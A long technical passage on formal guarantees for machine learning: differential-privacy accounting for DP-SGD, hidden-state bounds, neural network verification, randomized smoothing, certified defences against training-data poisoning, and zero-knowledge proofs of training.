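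Random batches reduce the loss of privacy, because an observer does not know which steps used the record. Abadi and colleagues developed a way to add up the loss in this case, called the moments accountant. For an outcome o of one step, the privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of o with and without the record. The accountant bounds the log-moment

a(k) = log E[exp(k · privacy loss)]

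for many values of k. Log-moments add up over the steps, even though each step depends on the earlier ones, and the total gives δ as the smallest value of exp(a(k) − kε). In the full-batch example with μ = 1, a(k) is k(k+1)/2 after all 2,500 steps, and the method gives ε ≈ 5.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵, a little above the exact 4.4.

For batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues lowered the bound on ε to about 1.26, from 9.34 under the best earlier composition theorem.

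These figures depend on how the program chooses its batches. Abadi and colleagues assumed in their analysis that each example joins a batch independently, but for efficiency they shuffled the data and split it into batches. Kong and Ribero (2025), in *Privacy of the last iterate in cyclically-traversed DP-SGD on nonconvex composite losses*, warn that random sampling is very hard to implement for large datasets. They consider a guarantee calculated for random batches "effectively meaningless" if the program goes through the data in a fixed order. An outsider also has to trust that the company clipped the gradients and added the noise, unless a cryptographic proof confirms it.

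### Releasing only the final model

Composition bounds the privacy loss for an observer who sees every intermediate model, but most companies publish only the last one. Whether hiding the earlier models lowers the privacy loss depends on how later steps change the effect of earlier ones.

In the full-batch example, suppose the loss also has the same curvature λ in every direction, with ηλ = 0.01. Each step then multiplies the record's influence and the noise from earlier steps by ρ = 0.99. The record's contributions all point the same way and add up to at most 1/(1−ρ) = 100 units. The noise variances add up to σ²/(1−ρ²), which makes the standard deviation about 7.1σ. For the last iterate, μ therefore never exceeds 14.1/σ, or 0.28 for σ = 50, however long training lasts. Composition gives μ = 2 after 10,000 steps, and this value keeps growing with further training.

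*Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (Ye and Shokri, 2022) proved that the bound for the last iterate levels off in this way for every smooth, strongly convex loss, including when training uses small batches. The proof again uses strong convexity to show that two runs approach each other, and neither run has to reach the minimiser.

With no curvature, ρ = 1. The record's contributions add up to T and the noise has standard deviation σ√T, so μ is √T/σ, the same as when the observer sees every step. Convexity therefore does not improve the guarantee for a record used at every step unless something limits how far the weights can move.

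Releasing only the final model helps protect a record that training used early and never again. Feldman and colleagues named this effect privacy amplification by iteration in 2018. Suppose two runs are identical until one step uses the differing record, which separates their parameters by at most s. All later steps use the same data in both runs, so for a smooth convex loss and a small enough step size, they cannot push the parameters further apart.

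The noise then closes the gap gradually. Shifting the noise in one run by a vector of length a brings the runs closer by a and adds a privacy loss proportional to a². Closing the whole gap, of length s, in one step gives a loss proportional to s². Spreading it equally over k steps reduces this to k(s/k)² = s²/k. If training used a record 100 steps before the end, its privacy loss is a hundredth of what it would be if every model were public, and its μ is a tenth. For a record used in the last step, the loss is the same as if every model were public.

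Altschuler and Talwar extended this argument in 2022 to runs that use a record many times. They confine the weights to a convex set of diameter D, so two runs can never be more than D apart. Only the last k steps then matter, because their noise can hide any earlier gap. The noise must hide both this gap and the record's pushes during those steps, a squared distance of at most (s√k + D/√k)². The best choice, k = D/s, gives 4Ds, whereas composition gives Ts² after T steps. With D = 1 and s = 0.001, the bound stops growing after about 4,000 steps.

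### Losses that are not convex

*Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024) showed that the privacy bound can still level off without convexity if the weights stay in a bounded set and the loss is smooth. As in the stability bounds, each step can then multiply the gap by 1 + ηβ, so closing part of the gap later is less effective than closing it at once. For ηβ = 0.1, even unlimited later steps hide the gap only as well as about 4.8 steps would for a convex loss.

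With D = 1 and s = 0.001 as before, the squared distance levels off at about 0.22 rather than 0.004. Composition gives a smaller value until training has lasted more than 200,000 steps. The new bound is still only about a fifth of the squared diameter, which is what noise added once to the final model would have to hide.

Chien and Li also cover some losses that are not smooth. They require only that the gradient be Hölder continuous, which means it can change very steeply but cannot jump. They estimate the necessary constants for a two-layer network but do not claim that neural networks satisfy the condition in general.

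Kong and Ribero prove bounds for batches that come round in a fixed order. These need smooth losses and small steps, but the weights may be unbounded. Their main bound is proportional to

4(1 + Eθ)

where E is the number of passes through the data and θ measures how much of each pass's privacy loss remains. On the same scale, composition gives 2E. Suppose that each pass has 100 batches, and the step size times the largest curvature, upward or downward, is 0.01. If no gradient ever exceeds the clipping length, θ is about 0.027, and after 100 passes the bound is 14.7, compared with 200 for composition.

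If clipping changes gradients, however, the proof allows each step to stretch distances by a factor of at least √2. Then θ is at least ½ and the bound is at least 4 + 2E, slightly worse than composition. For a network, nobody can guarantee in advance that no gradient will exceed C, so the most favourable version of the theorem needs the kind of assumption that clipping was meant to remove.

Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, proved that no improvement is possible for all losses. He constructed a loss for a model with one weight. At each step, the gradient function reads the latest noisy value from the weight's lower digits, calculates how strongly that value suggests that a given record is in the training data, and adds the result to a running total in the higher digits. The final weight therefore contains the evidence from all the steps.

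The construction spreads each update over very many examples so that clipping doesn't destroy the total. Annamalai's test used ten billion examples equal to 0, with or without one example equal to 1. He simulated 5,000 runs on each dataset, and the privacy loss he measured from the final weight matched the composition bound for ε = 1, 2, 4 and 10. He leaves open whether ordinary network losses can leak as much.

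Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, studied a setting closer to ordinary networks. They let an attacker choose the gradient that the differing record contributes, while the other gradients came from real images. The attacker put the gradient's full length C into the coordinate of one weight, then checked how far that weight had moved after training. When the record contributed to all 250 steps, this attack on image classifiers reached the composition bound. In a large network the other gradients barely affect any single weight, so this case is close to the example with no curvature.

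When the record contributed only to every fifth or every twenty-fifth step, the attack fell short of the bound. To test whether a stronger attack could close the gap, Cebere and colleagues let the attacker also design the loss, with the record used only in the first step. The designed gradient pushes the weight as far as it can in one direction if the first noisy value was high, and in the opposite direction if it was low. When batches were large relative to the noise, the later pushes preserved all the evidence of whether the record was used. When batches were small, the measured leakage settled at a constant level above zero but below the composition bound. This suggests that hiding the steps helps with small batches, but doesn't prove it, since a better attack might exist.

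The positive and negative results apply to different situations:

| Result | Gradient of the loss | Other conditions | Effect of hiding the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and colleagues | convex and smooth loss | bounded gradients | protects records used early |
| Altschuler and Talwar | convex and smooth loss | bounded gradients and weights | bound levels off |
| Ye and Shokri | strongly convex and smooth loss | bounded effect of one record on the gradient | bound levels off |
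| Chien and Li | smooth, or at least without jumps | bounded weights | bound levels off, later and higher |
| Kong and Ribero | smooth | small steps, fixed batch order | smaller bound if gradients need no clipping |
| Annamalai | jumps | large batches | none |
| Cebere and colleagues | ordinary network, one gradient chosen by the attacker | record used at every step | none |
| Cebere and colleagues | jumps | record used once, small batches | some protection appears to remain |

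Annamalai's loss rounds the weight to read its digits, so its gradient jumps and the loss has no smoothness constant. Replacing the jumps with steep ramps would give it one, but when the constant is large enough, Chien and Li's bound reduces to composition. The attack at every step doesn't contradict their theorem either, because after only 250 steps the record's combined pushes on the weights may not have come near the limit that a bounded set of weights would impose. For a real network, the useful bounds require a smoothness constant that nobody knows how to calculate, so composition remains the safe choice.

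Hidden steps also matter for deletion. Cebere and colleagues point out that if a record's influence levels off above zero, further noisy training on the remaining data cannot remove it completely. This limits Langevin unlearning for networks.

### The cost in practice

DP-SGD avoids an assumption about the loss function but reduces accuracy. According to Cebere and colleagues, training large networks from scratch with differential privacy typically gives either a weak guarantee or a much less accurate model. Earlier audits by Nasr and colleagues found attacks that reach the composition bound when the steps are public, so loose accounting does not explain the tradeoff in that case. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that results depend heavily on the clipping length, noise, learning rate and batch size, and that DP-SGD can amplify existing biases.

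In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with DP-SGD. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Ignoring the tiny δ, this means that an observer who starts out 50% sure that a given piece of text was in the training data can become at most 88% sure. Google judged the model about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier.

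The guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than people. If someone's details appear in ten sequences, the general rule for groups gives only ε = 20, which allows some outcomes to be almost 500 million times more likely with the details than without them. A fact repeated in many documents therefore has hardly any formal protection, and the model can learn it like any other common fact.

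## Robustness certificates against changed inputs and changed training data

Differential privacy limits how far one record can shift the distribution of trained models, whereas a robustness certificate proves that a single prediction stays the same. There are two kinds of certificate. An input certificate applies to a fixed, trained network and covers changes to its input, such as slightly altered pixels in a photograph. A poisoning certificate covers changes to the training data, so it must hold for every network that training could produce from the altered data.

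Input certificates have never required a unique training optimum. The proof uses the network's weights as they are, whether training converged, stopped early or ended in a poor local minimum. Training still affects what share of inputs can be certified. Le and Cao found that this share varied greatly between random seeds, but each proof applied to one trained network and did not depend on the others.

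### The distance to a linear boundary

A linear classifier with two classes computes the score wᵀx + b and predicts the class from its sign. Changing the input by a vector δ changes the score by wᵀδ, which is at most ‖w‖·‖δ‖ in size. The prediction therefore cannot change until δ has length

|wᵀx + b|/‖w‖

and a change of just over this length in the direction of w, or directly against it, does flip the prediction. With w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (1, 0.5), the score is 5 and the distance is 1. Work on images often limits the change to each pixel value instead of the total length. If each coordinate can change by at most ε, the score changes by at most 7ε, so the prediction is safe for every ε below 5/7, or about 0.71.

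The same argument works for a network if its score has a known Lipschitz constant L, because a score of s then cannot reach zero within a distance of s/L. The simplest way to find L is to multiply together the most that each layer can stretch a distance. The product is usually far too big, since no single input change gets the maximum stretch at every layer. Developers can avoid this by building networks whose layers stretch distances very little. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that such Lipschitz-based methods have been the best available on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change by up to 8/255.

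### Searching over inputs

For a general network, let m(x) be the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score. An exact verifier has to decide whether

m* = min m(x′), over all inputs x′ within the allowed distance of x

is positive. The weights stay fixed in this problem and the input varies. The problem is usually not convex, but the certificate depends only on the lowest value m*, not on where it occurs. If ten different inputs share the lowest margin, the proof is just as good. Even m* itself is more than the proof requires, because any positive number that provably lies below m* is enough. Deletion certificates and output perturbation, by contrast, need to know how far a minimiser moves.

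A network with one input and four ReLU units illustrates this. Let x range from −1 to 1, and let the margin be

m(x) = 0.8 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x) + 2·max(0, x − ½) + 2·max(0, −x − ½)

The graph is shaped like a W. Its lowest value is 0.3, at both x = ½ and x = −½, so the prediction is safe even though the minimiser is not unique.

A ReLU unit outputs either zero or its input. Once a verifier knows which of these applies to every unit, the network is linear and the lowest margin is easy to find. A unit is unsettled if its input t can be negative or positive within the allowed region. With k unsettled units there are up to 2ᵏ patterns to consider. If t lies between l < 0 and u > 0, a variable s that is either 0 or 1 describes the unit's output y exactly:

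y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ us, y ≤ t − l(1 − s)

These conditions force y = t when s = 1 and y = 0 when s = 0. Software for mixed-integer optimisation can solve the resulting problem.

Deciding whether some allowed input changes a ReLU network's answer is NP-complete. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) credits the original proof to the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex. That paper translated the logic problem 3-SAT into a network. If the variables are 0 or 1, a clause such as "p or not q or r" can become a unit max(0, q − p − r), which equals 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The expression p − max(0, 2p − 1) is zero only when p is 0 or 1, so further units can rule out the values in between. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that proving that no allowed input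 changes the answer is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. Unless P = NP, no exact verifier can handle every network in polynomial time, though particular networks can be much easier.

### Relaxing, then splitting

Most verifiers first replace the exact problem with an easier one. If s can take any value between 0 and 1, the conditions on y describe a triangle:

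y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l)

The triangle contains every output the unit can produce and some it cannot. Minimising the margin over this larger convex set gives a lower bound on m*. A positive bound is therefore a valid certificate, but m* may still be positive when the bound is negative.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin in the example |
|---|---|
| Separate range for each unit | −1.2 |
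| Triangle for each unit | −0.2 |
| Triangles after splitting at x = 0 | 0.3 |
| True minimum | 0.3 |

The crudest method calculates a separate range for each unit, so it allows max(0, x) and max(0, −x) to both equal 1, which is impossible. The triangle relaxation captures part of the relation between the two units but is still too loose to prove the certificate. Splitting the inputs at x = 0 makes both units linear in each half, so the triangle relaxation gives the exact answer there.

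In branch and bound, the verifier calculates a bound, splits the problem wherever the bound is too weak, and repeats until either every piece has a positive bound or the verifier finds an input that changes the prediction.

Leading verifiers reduce the computation needed for each bound by replacing the lower two sides of the triangle with a single straight line. On the half from 0 to 1, the line c(x − ½) lies below max(0, x − ½) for any slope c between 0 and 1. The margin is then at least the smaller of 0.8 − c and c − 0.2. The best slope, ½, gives a bound of 0.3. If the search stops early at a slope of 0.3, the bound is 0.1, which is still positive and so still proves the result. The optimisation inside the verifier therefore doesn't have to converge either.

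### Certified accuracy in 2026

Verification tools have improved greatly on some early test problems. According to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Reluplex could take several hours to find the smallest harmful change for one input to a 300-unit network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 tasks about aircraft collision-avoidance networks of that size, within the limit of 116 seconds per task. Four tools also solved all 100 tasks that encoded 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables.

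The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties for it, which covered changes to as little as one pixel and as many as all 150,528 pixel values. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Difficulty depends more on how many units the allowed changes leave unsettled and how close the lowest margin is to zero.

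The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer. Much of this research still uses a seven-layer convolutional network, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) does to match recent work. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks of this type trained to be easy to certify, with the verifier α,β-CROWN running for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images.

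| Dataset and change per pixel value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

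For the smallest changes on CIFAR-10, the wide network looks less robust than the standard network, but this could be an effect of the time limit. If every image whose check didn't finish were safe, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. Finding out would take a lot of computation, since the 2,994 unfinished tasks across the six networks used about 35 days of computing time without giving an answer.

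A certificate is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. Verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an input very close to a boundary can change class when the network runs on different software. Verifiers can also have bugs. In the competition's main track, Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winner and 94 for the tool in fourth place.

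Some false proofs would be hard to notice. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 tasks on small vision transformers, while the overall winner reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed tasks with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT had ten incorrect results elsewhere. The competition's organisers eventually want to require tools to support their certificates with proofs that other programs could check.

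### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the search over inputs by certifying a majority vote over the predictions of any classifier f, rather than f itself. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of the input many times and return the class that f predicts most often.

Suppose f returns class A with probability p_A on noisy copies of x. Moving x by δ shifts the distribution of noisy inputs by δ. The probability of A falls most if the region that f assigns to A has probability p_A under the old distribution and the lowest possible probability under the new one. This worst-case region consists of the points where the old density is highest relative to the new density. For two Gaussian distributions of the same shape, this ratio depends only on the position along δ, so the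 region is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x in the direction of δ. After the move, the probability of A is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

By the same argument, a runner-up with probability at most p_B can rise to no more than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Class A stays ahead as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

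R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.64. A change of length 0.5 can lower the probability of A to no lower than 0.61 and raise the runner-up's to no higher than 0.39. At length 0.64, both probabilities could be ½.

The theorem makes no assumption about f, which can even be discontinuous. Without further information about f, no larger radius is possible, because f could be the classifier with the flat boundary used in the proof. If f is linear with two classes, R equals the input's exact distance to the boundary. The approach grew out of differential privacy. An earlier version by Lecuyer and colleagues used privacy inequalities, with noise on the input hiding a change to the input just as noise on the gradients hides a change to a training record.

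Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a network, so the certificate relies on sampling and has a small chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all receive class A, we can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of about 3.2σ. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that, on handwritten digits, plain smoothing with σ = 0.25 had a certified accuracy of 69.0% at radius 0.75 and zero at radius 1. With σ = 0.5, the figures were 82.6% and 70.6%.

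Because f can be any function, it can remove noise from the image before passing it to a standard classifier. Large pre-trained classifiers can therefore be certified even if they were never trained on noisy images. In the digit experiments with σ = 0.25, using a pre-trained diffusion model this way raised certified accuracy at radius 0.75 to 90.2%. SmoothMix, which trains the classifier specifically for smoothing, reached 96.9%.

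*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies denoising to full-size ImageNet photographs, using a large transformer that correctly classifies 88.6% of clean validation images. In the comparison by *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), diffusion-based methods still had the best certified accuracy on ImageNet, but the paper's own alternative ran 9 to 12 times faster.

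These figures are not directly comparable with the branch-and-bound results, since smoothing limits the total length of the change rather than the change to each pixel value. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, changing each by 2/255 gives a total length of 0.43, and changing each by 8/255 gives 1.74. In a photograph with 150,528 values, a radius of 0.5 allows a change of only about a third of one brightness level per value if all of them change by the same amount. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at that radius, with an ordinary accuracy of 67%.

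### Poisoned training data and a convex loss

An attacker who can post reviews, edit web pages or open user accounts may be able to change what a model learns. A certificate against this has to account for how the altered data affects training. Differentially private training gives a statistical bound on this effect, but the bound weakens quickly as the number of poisoned records grows.

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) bounds the average test loss of a classifier trained with a convex loss. An attacker adds qn poisoned examples to n clean ones, the defender removes outliers by a fixed rule, and training minimises the loss on the remaining examples. The proof compares the trained model with any fixed parameters w.

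| Step | Premise |
|---|---|
| Test loss is close to the average loss on the clean training data | the model does not overfit |
| That average is at most the total loss on clean and poisoned data, divided by n | losses are never negative |
| The trained model's total loss is at most the total loss at w | training reaches the lowest value |
| The total at w, divided by n, is at most U(w) | every poisoned example passed the outlier rule |

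Here U(w) is the average clean loss at w plus q times the largest loss of any permitted example at w. The argument also assumes that removing outliers hardly changes the clean data. If the average clean loss at some w is 0.02 and no permitted example has a loss above 0.2 there, then adding 30% poisoned data can raise the clean training loss to at most 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. A convex loss also makes U(w) convex, so the defender can find a w that gives nearly the lowest bound.

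The third step requires training to reach the lowest value of the loss. If several models share that value, the bound covers all of them. If training stops slightly above it, the bound loosens by the difference. But a network can end in a local minimum far above the lowest value. Steinhardt and colleagues say that their bounds are invalid for non-convex losses because an attacker could choose data that steer training into a bad local minimum.

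A defender who has already trained a network can skip the third step by measuring the final training loss, which bounds the loss on the clean part of the data. This bound is available only after training, so it can't guarantee protection against attacks in advance. It is also nearly useless for a network that fits almost all its training data, because the first step then fails.

Even in the convex case, the results depend strongly on the data and on the outlier rule. With 30% poisoned data, Steinhardt and colleagues certified error rates of at most 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and at most 10% for telling dogs from fish in photographs. The strongest attacks they tried reached an error rate of 4%. For film reviews, 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 12% to 23%.

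These figures are for a defender who knows the true centre of each class, which nobody does in practice. When the defender estimated the centres from the poisoned data, an attack with 30% poisoned examples raised the error on the digits to 40%.

### Voting among networks trained on separate data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) certifies individual predictions without assuming anything about the loss. The method divides the training data into k partitions, trains one network on each, and returns the class with the most votes. A fixed formula assigns each example to a partition based only on that example's content, so altering one example cannot move the others to different partitions. Bourtoule and colleagues use the same kind of partitioning to delete records.

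Inserting or deleting one example changes one partition and therefore at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and reduces the lead by two. If the winner has n_A votes and the runner-up n_B, the prediction survives any

⌊(n_A − n_B)/2⌋

insertions and deletions, before allowing for ties. A lead of 80 votes tolerates 40. An altered example counts as a deletion and an insertion, possibly in different partitions, so the same lead tolerates only 20 altered examples. If a tie would go to the runner-up, the numbers fall to 39 and 19.

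The proof treats each network as a black box and holds however badly the network reacts to a poisoned example, because that example can change at most one vote. It does require each network to be a deterministic function of its partition, so that an unchanged partition always produces the same vote. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples before training and fix the random seed.

The method improves when the attacker can change labels but not images, because all the networks can then share features learned from the whole set of unlabelled images. Examples are assigned to partitions by image alone, so a changed label affects only one partition, and a lead of 80 votes now tolerates 40 changed labels. The table shows the largest attack for which half of the test images still have a correct, certified prediction.

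| Dataset | Possible attack | Networks | Accuracy without attack | Changes tolerated | Total training time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | insertions and deletions | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | insertions and deletions | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | insertions and deletions | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| German traffic signs | insertions and deletions | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
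| MNIST digits | changed labels | 3,000 | 93.9% | 645 | 8 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | changed labels | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 | 5.5 hours |

The times for changed labels exclude the time spent learning the shared features. Using more networks allows a larger lead in the vote, but each network then learns from fewer examples. With 250 networks on CIFAR-10, each trains on about 200 images and is right only 35% of the time. Nine insertions among 50,000 images is a very small attack, so the certificate for the general case is weak on anything harder than digits.

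The method also covers backdoors, in which poisoned examples teach the network to react to a hidden pattern. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), this holds only if the pattern does not already fool the networks trained on clean data. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), no defence can do better than partition voting by more than a constant factor if an unproven conjecture about poisoning is true and the individual networks learn from as few examples as possible.

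The vote count can understate the protection, because changing a network's vote may take more than one poisoned example. If an attacker must change three labels to flip each vote, a lead of 80 votes tolerates about 120 label changes instead of 40. For sufficiently wide networks, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses a kernel description of training to calculate exactly how many label changes it takes to flip a vote, and obtains stronger guarantees with few partitions.

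Certified accuracy in the table is computed as if the attacker could choose a new set of poisoned examples for each test image, but a real attacker has to use one set against all of them. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) calculates how many predictions survive a single shared attack. It also extends partition voting to generated text by treating the choice of each next token as a classification problem.

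### Bounding the whole training run

Partition voting requires a company to change how it trains. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) instead analyses a training procedure the company already uses. It treats the entire training run as one calculation whose input is the dataset, then applies the range calculations that verifiers use for a single network.

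The method keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter. Both start at the known initial value. At each step the algorithm:

1. bounds the gradient of every example in the batch over all parameter settings within the current limits;
2. adds the worst effect of altering any n examples in the batch;
3. subtracts the largest possible update from each lower limit and the smallest possible update from each upper limit, where an update is the step size times the gradient and can be negative.

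Any training run on data with at most n altered examples per batch ends with its parameters within the final limits. If a prediction is the same for every parameter setting within those limits, no permitted attack can change it. If attackers can insert arbitrary examples, training also has to clip the gradients. The proof covers a fixed number of steps from a fixed start with a fixed data order, so it holds whether or not training approaches a minimum.

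However, the calculated limits can spread much faster than real runs do. In the earlier task of estimating a mean from 100 numbers with full gradient steps of size 0.01, an attacker might be able to shift one number by up to 1 in either direction. The possible results would never span more than 0.02, because the loss is strongly convex and each step pulls different runs together. The calculated limits would nevertheless move apart. The method doesn't account for the gradient depending on the same parameter that the step updates, so it combines the lowest parameter with the gradient at the highest one. This multiplies the gap between the limits by 1.01 at each step, whereas the true factor is 0.99.

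| Steps | True range of results | Calculated range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 419 |

The method does not require convexity and does not benefit from it in this example. Sosnin and colleagues often need large batches or fewer passes through the data than usual to get a meaningful guarantee. The limits also become looser as networks get deeper, and when training uses the standard loss for problems with more than two classes.

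However, the analysis typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training and produces one model rather than thousands. Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans, using batches of 6,000. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the pre-trained model's accuracy until the attacker could change about 600 labels in each batch. For changed labels on handwritten digits, the method beat an earlier certificate for linear models against small attacks, but it never beat partition voting.

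Tighter limits are possible but take much more computation. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) write the full training run as a single mixed-integer problem, with a 0-or-1 variable for every ReLU unit on every example at every step. A network with 50 hidden units, trained for 100 steps on batches of 100, needs about 500,000 such variables. They therefore also study convex relaxations and versions that consider only a few steps at a time.

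The same calculation can also prove that a particular prediction would stay the same if the model were retrained with n training records removed, whichever n they are, as long as the new run uses the same starting weights and data order. This is useful to someone who relies on the prediction, but it is not a deletion certificate, because the weights may still reveal the records.

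## Verifying training by checking that the model is near the optimum

Deletion certificates and privacy bounds protect people only if the company used the method they describe. A proof of training lets an outsider, called the verifier, check this without seeing the data. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that hides the data but prevents the company from changing it later. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the verifier that a calculation on the committed data has the claimed result and reveals nothing else. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues) sets out the security guarantees such a proof should provide.

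The most direct way to verify training is to prove every step of the run, but the work this takes grows with the number of steps. If the loss has a unique minimiser, the data and the loss determine the best model, so the verifier can check only that the company's model is close to it, without checking how the company found it.

### Testing the gradient

Tan and colleagues base their proof on optimum vicinity, which means that the model w lies within a stated distance r of the unique minimiser w*. Nobody can calculate w* exactly, but by the gradient-to-distance bound, a company with a λ-strongly convex loss only has to prove that

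‖∇F(w)‖ ≤ λr

for its committed model and data. This takes one pass through the data, however long training took, and the result does not depend on which algorithm produced the model.

The test needs a known lower limit on the curvature of the loss. Without a penalty, the logistic regression loss gets flatter as the weights grow, so its lowest curvature between w and w* depends on w*, which is unknown. An L2 penalty of strength λ solves this by adding λ to the curvature everywhere. Both parties must agree on λ beforehand, because each value gives a different minimiser and the company could otherwise choose the λ whose minimiser it prefers.

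Rounding can also let a false claim pass if the proof rounds the gradient down. Tan and colleagues therefore calculate a lower bound, rounded down, and an upper bound, rounded up, for every intermediate number, and compare the final upper bound with the claimed distance. They also replace the logistic function σ, which takes a lot of computation to evaluate inside a proof, with two piecewise linear functions, one below σ and one above it. For positive inputs σ bends downward, so chords supply the lower function and tangents the upper one, and for negative inputs the roles are reversed.

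These precautions account for nearly all of the certified distance. Tan and colleagues trained 1,000 logistic regressions on census records, and every model was within 0.00001 of the minimiser when checked with ordinary arithmetic. The limits used in the proof add between 0.0066 and 0.0082, mostly because σ has only 20 straight pieces. Using more pieces would tighten the bound with little extra work.

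A small distance also limits the error in predictions. The slope of σ is at most ¼, so the predicted probability for a feature vector x differs from the minimiser's by at most

‖x‖r/4

The census data have 44 standardised features, so a typical ‖x‖ is about √44, or 6.6. With r = 0.01, the probability for such an x is off by at most 0.017.

### Choosing a convenient seed

Tan and colleagues also argue that a proof of the whole training run can be too weak. A company could train honestly with 1,000 different random seeds, keep the model that rejects a particular loan applicant, and give a valid proof of that run.

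To measure this risk, they trained logistic regressions with 1,000 seeds on each of five datasets and counted the test records whose predicted class changed with at least one seed. They then drew 1,000 random models within distance r of a nearly exact minimiser and repeated the count. The table covers confident predictions, for which the reference model's probability is below 0.45 or above 0.55.

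| Dataset | Records | Changed by some seed | Changed at r = 0.1 | At r = 0.05 | At r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 30,162 | 3.67% | 0.95% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 3.32% | 0.76% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Heart disease | 246,013 | 1.50% | 0.43% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Chess, smaller sample | 524,287 | 13.54% | 2.48% | 0.34% | 0.00% |
| Chess, larger sample | 1,048,575 | 13.40% | 3.10% | 0.10% | 0.00% |

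Among the less confident predictions, some seed changed 43–49%, and some model within 0.01 of the minimiser still changed 10–16%.

Since these losses have a unique minimiser, the seed can affect the trained model only if training stops before reaching it. Changing a typical census prediction by 0.05 requires moving the weights by at least 0.03. Choosing among the 1,000 census models that came within 0.00001 of the minimiser could not have changed any confident prediction, so the seed experiment must have included models much further from convergence. The gradient test removes the company's choice by requiring it to finish training.

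The random models understate how much a company could change the score wᵀx within a given distance, because a random change to the weights usually has only a small component along x. The heart data have 121 features, so a typical x has length 11. At r = 0.1, the largest change in the score among 1,000 random models is about 0.3, but a company that moves the weights along x can change it by 1.1. The result for r = 0.01 is more secure, because the formula above protects every confident prediction for an x of length up to 20, whichever model the company picks.

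Proofs of the whole training run can also prevent the company from selecting a seed. In *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024), the company commits to one random number, the verifier then supplies another, and the two together determine the seed. The gradient test still requires less computation.

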